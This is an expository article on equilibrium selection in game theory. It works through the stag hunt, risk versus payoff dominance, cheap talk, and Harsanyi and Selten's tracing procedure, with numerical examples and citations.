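# Equilibrium selection: which outcome to expect when a game has many equilibria

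## Why a game can have many equilibria, and why that matters

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its main tool is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists apply the concept to auctions and competition between firms, political scientists to voting and arms control, and biologists to animal behaviour. If a game has exactly one equilibrium, the concept gives a definite prediction. But many games have several, and equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which to expect, and on what grounds.

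### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each combination of actions. Players who are unsure what the others will do compare their actions by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

A stag hunt is a game with a good equilibrium that is risky to aim for and a worse equilibrium that is safe. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace the story to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's discourse on inequality. Each hunter decides independently whether to help the others hunt a stag or to go after hares, which a hunter can catch alone. Suppose two hunters choose at the same time and cannot talk. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row.

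| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what they expect the others to do. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag should also hunt stag, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, while one who expects the other to hunt hare should hunt hare, for 2 instead of 0. So "both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are Nash equilibria, and they are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does strictly worse. One hunter on stag and the other on hare is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by switching.

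A hunter may be unsure what the other will do. Let p be the probability that the other hunts stag. The expected payoff is then 4p from hunting stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from hunting hare. Stag is a best response only if 4p is at least 2 + p, that is, if p is at least 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should therefore hunt hare.

The same number gives the game its third equilibrium, which is in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. If each hunter hunts stag with probability 2/3, the other is indifferent between the two actions, so neither can gain by switching. Each hunter's expected payoff is 8/3, or about 2.67, and on 4 days out of 9 one of them hunts stag alone. This equilibrium isn't strict, because every alternative does equally well against it, and the slightest change in what a hunter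 expects the other to do makes one action better. The economist John Harsanyi showed that the probabilities can also be interpreted as the other player's beliefs, without anyone choosing at random. Under that interpretation, a hunter does better by hunting stag only if he believes the other will do so with probability above 2/3.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, but the theorem sets no upper limit on the number. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, cites a result that a game with k equilibria in unmixed strategies has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in total, barring exact coincidences among the payoffs. The stag hunt has two equilibria in unmixed strategies, so it must also have a third equilibrium.

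This game has more than one equilibrium because the hunters' choices reinforce each other. The advantage of stag over hare is 3p − 2, which rises from −2 when the other hunter is certain to hunt hare to +1 when the other is certain to hunt stag. Economists call actions strategic complements when each player gains more from raising their own action as others raise theirs. Van Damme and Carlsson list situations with this structure. A farmer can eat what the farm grows or take it to market, but the trip is worth making only if other people go too. A team member's effort achieves nothing unless enough colleagues also work.

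### Two other shapes of the problem

The two hunters prefer the same equilibrium, but the players in the battle of the sexes prefer different ones. A couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the first of two events and the other prefers the second. If both go to the first, the payoffs are 3 and 1; if both go to the second, 1 and 3; if they go separately, each gets 0. Both ways of meeting are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4. They then meet with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 either would get if they always met at the other's favourite.

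The minimum-effort game goes in the other direction, with complete agreement about what is best and many more equilibria. Each player pays for their own effort and all are rewarded by the lowest effort in the group. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, took a version with seven effort levels into the laboratory. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff rule, in dollars:

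payoff = 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Suppose everyone chooses 5. A player who moves up to 6 pays another 10 cents without raising the minimum. A player who drops to 4 saves 10 cents of effort but lowers the minimum by one level, which costs 20 cents. Either move reduces the player's earnings, and the same is true at every level, so the game has seven strict equilibria, each better for everyone than the one below it.

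The danger lies in being the only one who tries. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns 10 cents. Leave only levels 1 and 7 in the game and it becomes a stag hunt, with a sure 0.70 at level 1 against either 1.30 or 0.10 at level 7. Level 7 is then a best response only if the chance that *all* the others choose it is at least one half. With a single partner that is a modest demand. In a group of 15 who choose independently, each of the other 14 would have to be about 95 percent likely to choose 7. (The main experiments used groups of 14 to 16, and most of their members ended up at the bottom.)

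### Why stricter definitions don't settle it

From the 1960s on, game theorists tried to reduce the number of equilibria by using stricter definitions, called refinements, which remove some equilibria that look unreasonable. Nash's 1951 paper already contained a simple example of such an equilibrium. Two players each get 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if there is any chance that the other will choose the first action, a player does better by choosing it too. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection rules this equilibrium out by requiring that an equilibrium be the limit of equilibria in slightly altered games where players make rare mistakes.

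Selten's earlier refinement, subgame perfection, requires sensible play after every possible move, and so removes equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. If one hunter in the stag hunt sets off first, in full view of the other, there is still a Nash equilibrium in which the second plans to hunt hare whatever happens and the first hunts hare as a result. But the second hunter's plan isn't credible, because once the first goes after the stag, the second gets 4 by following and 3 by not following. Subgame perfection therefore rules out this equilibrium and leaves only the one in which both hunt the stag.

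When the hunters choose at the same moment, there is no later move to examine, and small mistakes don't rule out either equilibrium. Suppose the other hunter means to hunt stag but hunts hare by mistake with probability ε. Stag then pays 4 − 4ε and hare pays 3 − ε, so stag is better as long as ε is below 1/3. If the other hunter means to hunt hare but hunts stag by mistake with probability ε, hare is better as long as ε is below 2/3. In any strict equilibrium, each player's choice remains the best one if mistakes are rare enough. Crawford makes this point about the minimum-effort game, where all seven equilibria pass the test. Van Damme, surveying the field up to 1994, found that any strict equilibrium passes every such test proposed by then.

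Most refinements were designed for another purpose, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) distinguishes the question of which agreements would hold without outside enforcement from the questions of how players come to an agreement and which one they are likely to reach. These refinements address the first question by checking whether players who already expect a certain equilibrium would want to go through with it. A coordination game is one in which more than one equilibrium passes this check. Crawford names one exception, Harsanyi and Selten's general theory of equilibrium selection, which was built to choose between strict equilibria.

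### Nash's argument and the premise it needs

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave a reason to expect rational players to end up at an equilibrium. He never published those pages, but Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) quote them at length in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Nash assumed that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players can work it out and use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Suppose a theorist announces that in the stag hunt the rational outcome is for Ann to hunt stag and Bob to hunt hare. If Ann believes this, she expects Bob to hunt hare and hunts hare herself, so the prediction fails. Any prediction that is not a Nash equilibrium gives some player a reason to depart from it, so the unique rational prediction must be a Nash equilibrium.

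Nash's reasoning shows only that if reflection leads rational players to a unique outcome, that outcome is an equilibrium. "Both hunt stag" and "both hunt hare" are both equilibria, and nothing in the premises favours either. Ann may therefore play her part in one equilibrium while Bob plays his part in the other, producing an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. Crawford uses the term "strategic uncertainty" for doubt about what other players will do even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. In his view, this doubt puts in question whether playing an equilibrium strategy is rational in the first place.

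Multiple equilibria are less of a problem in some games. Nash noted that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks a strategy from any equilibrium, the result is also an equilibrium. He called games with this property solvable. The stag hunt and the battle of the sexes lack it. Nash gave a close relative of the battle of the sexes as an example of an unsolvable game and added that "empirical tests show a tendency" toward one of its two unmixed equilibria, but he didn't describe the tests. That equilibrium is the less risky of the two, in a sense that Harsanyi and Selten later defined precisely as risk dominance.

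Even common knowledge of rationality does not determine which action the two hunters will choose. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the payoffs and both hunters' rationality are common knowledge, each hunter can rule out any action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, then any action that becomes worse once those are gone, and so on. This procedure, called iterated dominance, eliminates nothing in the stag hunt, because each action is best against something the other hunter might do. Ann can justify hunting hare because she thinks Bob will, because she thinks Bob thinks she will, and so on indefinitely, and the same reasoning supports hunting stag equally well.

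Van Damme reports a result of Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that, in games with strategic complements, iterated dominance narrows each player's options to the range between the lowest and highest equilibrium. If these two are the same, the players can reason their way to the equilibrium without guessing what others expect. In the minimum-effort game, the range runs from 1 to 7, so iterated dominance eliminates nothing.

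Nash ran into this problem in his work on bargaining. Two people each demand a share, and get what they demand only if the demands are compatible. Every efficient division is then an equilibrium. To escape what he called "this troublesome non-uniqueness", he added a little uncertainty to the game, so that demands just beyond the feasible limit had some chance of success. As he let the uncertainty shrink to zero, only one division remained. Several later theories of selection also add a little noise and see which equilibrium is left when it vanishes, although they differ on where the noise should go.

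### Prediction, advice and design

"Which equilibrium?" can mean three different things, and an answer to one of them may be no use for the others.

The question of which equilibrium to expect can be a request to predict what the players will actually do. For this purpose, Nash's thesis offered a second interpretation of equilibrium, which requires far less of the players. Members of a large population play the game repeatedly with random partners and learn from experience which actions give higher payoffs. If behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium, but which one depends on where it began. In a village where 70 percent hunt stag, the average payoff is 2.8 for stag and 2.7 for hare, so more people take up stag. Where 60 percent do, the averages are 2.4 for stag and 2.6 for hare, so people switch to hare. Two villages with the same payoffs can therefore settle into different habits,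 and an observer can't predict which from the payoff table alone.

It can also be a request for advice about what a rational player *should* do. A hunter with a firm view of what the other will do only has to compare p with 2/3. The question is harder for a hunter who has no such view and hopes to reach one by reasoning. Advice given to both players can also become correct because they accept it. If both hunters trust a book that recommends hare, hare is the right choice for each of them, but this is no evidence that hare was the best advice to give.

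Lastly, a government, a firm or a platform may want to know which outcomes it can bring about. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a stag hunt with payoffs of 50, 0, 40 and 20 in place of 4, 0, 3 and 2, and the same threshold of 2/3. He imagines two islands where people meet in pairs every day to play it. By custom, people on one island expect friendliness and get 50 each, while people on the other expect aggression and get 20. Those on the second island are just as rational, and any of them who acted friendly alone would get 0 instead of 20. Myerson concludes that improvement has to come from someone with enough authority to shift everyone's expectations together, and that the reformer should aim for an equilibrium, because otherwise people will find reasons to abandon the plan. A designer who can change the payoffs could instead guarantee a lone stag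 hunter more than 2 in the original game, so that hunting hare is no longer the best response to hare.

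## The best equilibrium or the safest one: payoff dominance against risk dominance

In the stag hunt, the hunters do better if both hunt stag, but each is safer hunting hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made these considerations separate criteria in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, so "both hunt stag", which gives each hunter 4, payoff-dominates "both hunt hare", which gives each 2. Risk dominance compares how risky it is to play one's part in each equilibrium while unsure which one the other player has in mind, and "both hunt hare" risk-dominates "both hunt stag". In many games the two criteria select the same equilibrium. When they don't, a theorist has to decide which takes priority, and Harsanyi gave different answers in 1988 and 1995.

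### The case for the better equilibrium

The appeal of payoff dominance is clearest in a game where aiming for the better equilibrium carries no special risk. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, discusses one called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose H or L. They get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. H looks like the only sensible choice, and Colman reports that most game theorists see the appeal of the general principle behind it, that rational players will play their parts in an equilibrium that payoff-dominates all the others.

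That principle is surprisingly hard to derive from individual rationality. Extending an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Colman points out that Ann has a reason to choose H only if she has a reason to expect Bob to choose it. Bob is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Ann can't justify H by saying that its best case is better than L's and its worst case is no worse. Suppose Bob gets 7 instead of 0 when he chooses L and Ann chooses H. L is now better for Bob whatever Ann does, so Ann should choose L too, but by the best-case argument she would still choose H.

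Colman also rejects the idea that Ann should treat Bob's two choices as equally likely. If she did, she would expect a payoff of 3 from H and 1.5 from L, so she would choose H. But Bob can work this out and will certainly choose H too, which contradicts her assumption that his choices are equally likely. The objection disproves that assumption, but it doesn't undermine Ann's choice, because H is still best for her once she corrects the assumption.

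The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach avoided this circular reasoning by changing the question players ask. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what the other will do?" They work out which combination of actions is best for the group, then do their own part. In Hi-Lo, this leads both players to choose H without having to predict each other's choice. In the stag hunt, it leads both to hunt stag. Two people therefore reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if they reason as a pair about a matter on which their interests agree.

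The obvious worry is that the other hunter may not reason this way, and Bacharach allowed for it by giving each player only some probability of being a team reasoner. Call the probability w, and suppose that anyone else hunts hare. If team reasoners hunt stag, the average payoff per hunter is

4w² + 3w(1 − w) + 2(1 − w)² = 3w² − w + 2,

compared with 2 if everybody hunts hare. Stag is therefore the better plan for the pair once w is above 1/3, while a hunter who reasons individually needs a probability of 2/3. The difference has a price. At w = 1/2 the average rises to 2.25, but a team reasoner who follows the plan expects only 2, and could expect 2.5 by abandoning it for hare. Between 1/3 and 2/3, a team reasoner accepts a lower payoff for the sake of the pair. Since payoffs are supposed to measure everything a player values, including any concern for the other hunter, it isn't clear why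 an individually rational player would do that.

### Measuring the risk

Risk dominance doesn't require this change of viewpoint. Harsanyi and Selten defined it for games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria using deviation losses, meaning what a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who leaves "both hunt stag" gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who leaves "both hunt hare" gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare, so "both hunt hare" risk-dominates "both hunt stag".

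Van Damme gives other forms of the same definition that make it easier to see why anyone should care about this product. The 2/3 threshold for hunting stag comes straight from the deviation losses:

(loss at hare) / (loss at stag + loss at hare) = 2/3.

This threshold measures the resistance to leaving hare. Hare risk-dominates if the two players' thresholds sum to more than 1, and here they sum to 4/3.

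The comparison can also be drawn as a square, with Ann's probability that Bob hunts stag on one axis and Bob's probability that Ann does on the other. Stag is the best response for both hunters only where both probabilities are above 2/3, which is 1/9 of the square. Hare is the best response for both where both probabilities are below 2/3, which is 4/9 of the square. In the remaining 4/9, one hunter's best response is stag and the other's is hare. Each equilibrium's region is its basin of attraction, the set of beliefs from which best responses lead straight to it. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin.

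A shortcut for symmetric games is to find the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt that is hare. The shortcut fails in the battle of the sexes, where each partner would go to their own favourite event, alone. Comparing the products of the losses from deviating still works there. The losses are 3 and 1 at the first event and 1 and 3 at the second, so the products are equal and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. For larger games Harsanyi and Selten needed a more elaborate definition, based on their tracing procedure for adjusting beliefs step by step.

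The best argument for risk dominance is that payoff dominance ignores what happens when coordination fails. Van Damme uses a family of stag hunts in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hare gives x to each if both hunt it and x + 1 to a hunter who hunts it alone. The original game has x = 2. A hunter should choose stag only if the partner will do so with probability at least x/3. When x = 2.9, the hunter must be about 97 percent sure of the partner to choose stag. Compared with the payoff when both hunt hare, the hunter gains 1.1 if the partner also hunts stag and loses 2.9 otherwise. Payoff dominance still selects stag, as it does for every x between 0 and 3. Risk dominance selects stag when x is below 1.5 and hare when it is above.

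A rational hunter should arguably have better-founded beliefs about a rational partner than even odds. Colman's complaint about Hi-Lo applies here too, because if both hunters start from even odds and choose hare, the odds were wrong. As in Hi-Lo, though, correcting them only strengthens the choice. The more serious problem is that the starting point is arbitrary. If both hunters instead start by giving each other a 70 percent chance of hunting stag, both hunt stag, and correcting their beliefs strengthens that choice just as well. Risk dominance is therefore most convincing for strangers with no history and nothing else to go on.

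### Four axioms, and what they leave out

Harsanyi and Selten also showed that the product rule isn't an arbitrary choice. For the same class of two-by-two games, it is the only criterion that satisfies these four axioms:

1. **Asymmetry and completeness.** In every game, either the first equilibrium dominates the second, or the second dominates the first, or neither does, and only one of these holds.
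2. **Symmetry.** If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
3. **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best responses to every belief, the same equilibrium dominates in both.
4. **Payoff monotonicity.** If an equilibrium dominates or ties, and its payoff then rises for one player while all other payoffs stay the same, it dominates in the new game.

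Four short steps show how the axioms lead to hare. Take a battle of the sexes in which "both stag" gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, "both hare" gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, and a mismatch gives nothing. By symmetry there is a tie. Halve all of Bob's payoffs, and his best responses stay the same, so the tie remains. Next raise Bob's payoff at "both hare" from 1/2 to 2. By monotonicity, hare now dominates, and the game looks like this:

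| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is the original stag hunt with 3 subtracted from each hunter's payoff whenever the other hunter hunts stag. The subtraction is the same whichever action the hunter chooses, so it doesn't change which action is better, and the two games have the same best responses. By best-reply invariance, hare must dominate in the original game as well.

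But the subtraction changes which equilibrium is payoff dominant. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium in the original game and the hare equilibrium in the new one. So payoff dominance violates the third axiom, and van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten's full theory violates it too, because it compares equilibria by their payoffs.

I think payoff dominance and risk dominance differ mainly on the narrow question of whether a benefit that a hunter receives from the other's choice, and cannot influence, should affect what the hunter does.

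The answer is no for an individual reasoner but yes for a team reasoner, because the pair can influence that benefit by choosing together.

### Would it help to talk?

A natural defence of payoff dominance is that the hunters would agree on stag if they could talk, so they should behave as if they had. *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) argues that even a real agreement would carry no information. Suppose Ann tells Bob that she will hunt stag. If she means it, she wants him to hunt stag too, because she then gets 4 instead of 0. If she secretly intends to hunt hare, she still wants him to hunt stag, because she then gets 3 instead of 2. She would make the same announcement either way, so Bob learns nothing from it, and he could hardly learn more from an imagined agreement.

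Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, separate two properties that a message about one's plans can have. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. In Hi-Lo, "I will choose H" is both, since a player who plans to choose L would lose by persuading the other to choose H. In the stag hunt, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag should do so too. But it isn't self-signaling, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare also gains 1 when the partner hunts stag. Best-reply invariance disregards the part of the payoffs that produces this gain.

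*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo 2007) recounts Joseph Farrell's view that a self-committing message is enough. The view is reasonable because, if Ann expects Bob to believe her, announcing stag makes hunting it her best choice, so she has no motive to announce stag and then hunt hare. But this assumes that she expects Bob to believe her. If she thinks the chance that he will hunt stag is below 2/3, she'll hunt hare and announce stag anyway, in case it works. Aumann's argument is therefore strongest when the speaker has chosen what to hunt before speaking, and Farrell's when she chooses afterwards.

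Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still make the hunters much more likely to choose the stag. They can't prove this from rationality alone, because any game with messages that don't affect payoffs also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. They find that equilibrium absurd when nobody has a reason to lie, since people who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask whether it is credible. In the stag hunt, that credibility is in doubt. Their optimism is a judgement about how people behave, and the experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) only partly support it. Talk moved play towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred their opponent to make a particular choice.

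### Harsanyi's change of view

Harsanyi and Selten knew of this difficulty. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, notes that their book cites Aumann's example to illustrate the conflict between the two criteria. They put payoff dominance first and used risk dominance where payoff dominance gave no answer, as when the players prefer different equilibria. Their solution to the stag hunt was therefore stag. Van Damme describes the priority of payoff dominance as an assumption that rational players can rely on collective rationality, and he didn't find the arguments for it fully convincing. The assumption fits poorly with the rest of Harsanyi and Selten's approach, in which each player looks for a best response to what the others will do.

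Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, stopped giving priority to payoff dominance. His theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, and uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge. If one equilibrium has a higher probability than all the others, it is the solution. Risk became the deciding consideration, so in the stag hunt the theory selects the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare.

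The shared gain from the stag still matters without the priority, because a larger gain also raises the loss from deserting a partner who hunts it. If hunting stag together paid 6 instead of 4, that loss would be 3, the products would be 9 for stag and 4 for hare, and stag would be the choice under both criteria. The safer choice switches from hare to stag at a payoff of 5. Between 2 and 5, both hunters would be better off hunting stag together, but hare is safer.

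## Harsanyi and Selten's general theory: one rational solution for every game

Comparing products of deviation losses works only in two-by-two games. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed a procedure that selects a single equilibrium as the solution of any finite game. Nash had argued for equilibrium by assuming that a unique rational prediction exists, and Harsanyi and Selten tried to supply it.

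### Three requirements

Van Damme derives the theory from three postulates. First, a theory of rational play should recommend exactly one strategy to each player in every game. Second, no player should gain by departing from the recommendation when the others follow it. Third, the recommendation should depend only on the game's mathematical structure. Harsanyi and Selten named the third postulate the assumption of endogenous expectations. Under it, players' expectations of each other must come from the game itself, not from custom or past experience.

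The first two postulates restate Nash's premises. The third has surprising consequences in games such as the battle of the sexes. If the two partners trade places and the two events trade names, the game is unchanged, so a theory based only on the game's structure cannot favour one partner. Only the mixed equilibrium favours neither, so the theory selects it, even though both partners would do better by always meeting at the same event.

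The postulates also prevent a player from sending a message through an earlier move. Suppose Ann can take a sure payoff of 2 or turn it down and play the battle of the sexes with Bob. If she turns it down, Bob might infer that she is aiming for her payoff of 3, and go to her favourite event. Harsanyi and Selten don't allow this inference. The game that follows has the same structure as the battle of the sexes played on its own, so it has the same solution, which is worth 3/4 to Ann. She should therefore take the 2, and if she doesn't, Bob must conclude that she made a mistake. Van Damme considers both views coherent but incompatible. If Bob had the option instead, the same kind of inference would lead to his favourite event, so the battle of the sexes would need different solutions in different contexts.

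### From a game to a list of candidates

The procedure first alters the game so that each action has the same small probability ε of happening by mistake. It then solves the altered game and lets ε shrink to zero. A player who moves at several points counts as a separate agent at each one, and the agents make mistakes independently. This removes equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

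Next, the procedure divides the altered game into cells, which are groups of agents whose incentives depend only on one another's choices. If two pairs of hunters hunt in separate forests, each pair forms a cell, and the theory solves the two hunts separately.

The third step removes inferior actions. An action is inferior if another action is a best response to every belief that makes the first one a best response, and to some other beliefs as well. This step also replaces a set of equivalent actions with an even mixture of them.

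What remains may contain several formations. A formation is a set of actions for each player such that, if everyone expects only actions in these sets, all their best responses are in the sets too. A formation is primitive if it contains no smaller formation. In the stag hunt, "both hunt stag" is a primitive formation, and so is "both hunt hare". The mixed equilibrium isn't, because either action alone is also a best response to it. Each primitive formation supplies one candidate for the solution, so the stag hunt has two.

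The last step compares the candidates, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, and keeps those that the others dominate least. In the stag hunt, this leaves only the equilibrium where both players hunt stag. In the battle of the sexes, the two candidates tie on both criteria, so the theory replaces them with a new candidate, found by starting the tracing procedure from an even mixture of the two.

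### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi (1975), in *The tracing procedure*, had introduced this method before the full theory existed. It starts from prior beliefs, meaning each player's preliminary view of what the others will do. If players simply chose best responses to their priors, their choices might contradict the beliefs behind them. The tracing procedure removes the contradiction gradually, using a number t that runs from 0 to 1. At each t, a player's payoff from an action is

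t × (payoff against the others' current plans) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior beliefs).

At t = 0 only the priors matter, and each player usually has a single best action. At t = 1 the priors no longer matter, and the players are in the original game. The linear tracing procedure follows the equilibrium continuously from t = 0 to t = 1. Van Damme interprets t as the players' degree of confidence in the solution they are working towards. The players go through the whole process mentally before anyone acts.

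Suppose Ann starts by thinking that Bob will hunt stag with probability 0.8, while Bob gives Ann a probability of only 0.5. Stag is worthwhile above 2/3, so at t = 0 Ann plans to hunt stag and Bob plans to hunt hare. As t rises, each takes more account of the other's plan. With Bob planning to hunt hare, Ann's payoffs are

- stag: 3.2(1 − t)
- hare: 2.8(1 − t) + 2t

and hare becomes better for her at t = 1/6. With Ann planning to hunt stag, Bob's payoffs are

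- stag: 2(1 − t) + 4t
- hare: 2.5(1 − t) + 3t

and stag would become better for him at t = 1/3. Ann reaches her switching point first. Once she plans to hunt hare, Bob no longer has a reason to change, and both plan to hunt hare from then on.

Different priors can reverse the order. If Ann is certain that Bob will hunt stag and Bob thinks she will do so with probability 0.6, Bob switches to stag at t = 1/6, before Ann would switch to hare at t = 1/3, so both end up hunting stag. When the priors lie on opposite sides of 2/3, the outcome is stag if the lower prior plus half the higher one is more than 1, and hare if it is less. Best responses alone leave 4/9 of all pairs of priors unresolved. Tracing resolves almost all of these, mostly in favour of hare. Overall, 1/6 of all pairs lead to stag and 5/6 to hare.

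### Where the priors come from

Since the outcome depends on the priors, Harsanyi and Selten needed a rule for choosing them. To test two equilibria for risk dominance, they supposed that everyone knows the solution is one of the two. Bob assumes that Ann thinks he already knows which one it is. She gives some probability z to the stag equilibrium and will hunt stag if z is above 2/3 and hare if it is below. Bob doesn't know z, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A third of those values lie above 2/3, so his prior probability that Ann will hunt stag is 1/3.

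Ann reasons about Bob in the same way. Both priors are below 2/3, so both hunters plan to hunt hare at t = 0, and neither has a reason to switch along the path. Hare therefore risk-dominates stag. The stag equilibrium appears in the intermediate games only when t reaches 1/2. It lies on a branch that connects it to the mixed equilibrium but never meets the path from the priors.

In games with two players and two actions each, this construction always agrees with the product of deviation losses. In van Damme's family of stag hunts, each player gets x if both hunt hare, and stag is the better choice when the other player hunts stag with probability above x/3. The prior probability of stag is 1 − x/3, which exceeds this threshold when x is below 1.5. The product rule also switches from stag to hare at x = 1.5.

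Colman objected to treating a rational partner's two actions as equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten instead treat all levels of the partner's confidence as equally likely, which is an improvement because the resulting prior reflects the payoffs. But equal likelihood is still an assumption about ignorance. If Bob considered only values of z from 0.6 to 1, all equally likely, his prior would be 5/6. If Ann did the same, the procedure would lead both to stag.

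### Ties and the logarithmic version

Linear tracing has no unique answer for some priors. If Ann is certain that Bob will hunt stag and Bob thinks she will do so with probability 1/2, both reach their switching points at t = 1/3. One path from there leads to stag, another to hare and a third to the mixed equilibrium. Such ties are rare if the priors are arbitrary, but symmetric games produce them systematically. In the battle of the sexes, if each partner starts with even odds on the other's choice, each first plans to go to their own favourite event, and both want to switch at t = 1/2.

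Harsanyi and Selten's remedy was to add a term to each player's payoff:

ε(1 − t)α × (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the player gives to each action).

Here ε is a small positive number and α is the largest difference the player's own choice can make to their payoff. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so each player gives every action a positive probability, and sudden switches become gradual. The logarithmic tracing procedure follows the path to t = 1 for a given ε, then lets ε shrink to zero. In the battle of the sexes, the added term is symmetric between the partners, so the result is the mixed equilibrium. In the limit, each partner's probability of going to their own favourite event stays at 1 until t = 1/2 and then falls smoothly to 3/4.

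Harsanyi and Selten claimed that this construction always works. Schanuel, Simon and Zame (1991), in *The Algebraic Geometry of Games and the Tracing Procedure*, found gaps in the argument. As van Damme explains, the path for a given ε may fail to continue as a single curve, and the endpoints were not guaranteed to converge as ε shrank. Schanuel, Simon and Zame repaired the construction by proving that it fails for at most finitely many values of ε. Every other ε gives a unique path, and the endpoints of these paths converge to an equilibrium. They also proved that the logarithmic version agrees with the linear one wherever the linear one gives a unique answer, which it does for almost all priors.

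### Objections

The theory gives definite answers to problems that have long troubled economists. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar and one would get α dollars if they failed to agree. The solution gives that person the larger of √α and 1/2. A fallback of up to 25 cents makes no difference, but one of 36 cents raises the share to 60 cents. Some other answers are hard to interpret. Werner Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of an art object that might be a forgery, and found that the predicted price jumped at certain parameter values. They admitted they had no plausible explanation for this.

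Risk dominance can also be intransitive in games larger than two by two. One equilibrium may risk-dominate a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Harsanyi and Selten gave an example themselves. Comparing pairs then produces no overall winner. Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed replacing risk dominance with a transitive measure of how strongly each equilibrium resists the others. But their solution depends on how the resistances of individual players are combined, and they did not choose among several ways of doing this.

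The answer can also depend on how many times the analyst lists an action. In van Damme's example, the second player's choice matters only if the first player has made one of two mistakes, and each mistake calls for a different response. Because every listed action has the same chance of happening by mistake, listing one of the mistakes twice makes it twice as likely, and the second player should prepare for that one. Listing the other mistake twice instead reverses the recommendation, even though the players' real options haven't changed. The assumed mistakes can even lead the theory to recommend a dominated strategy.

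A more general problem is that the theory excludes context. On Myerson's two islands, people play the same stag hunt but have opposite customs. The theory has to give both islands the same solution, so as a prediction it is wrong about one of them. Adding the islanders' history to the game, as a defender might suggest, doesn't solve the problem. That history consists of earlier rounds of the same stag hunt, and the last round has the same structure whatever happened before it, so the theory still gives it the same solution.

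The theory should apply better to strangers who play an unfamiliar game only once. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 newly designed games, and used equilibrium with Harsanyi–Selten selection as a benchmark for predicting their choices. Language-model agents with instructions based on different depths of strategic reasoning gave people's choices 1.38 times as much probability as the benchmark did, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive hierarchy model, in which players reason only a few steps about each other. The benchmark therefore did slightly better than a standard behavioural model. But many of the games were competitive or had a dominant strategy, so the study tested equilibrium reasoning as a whole more than the selection rule.

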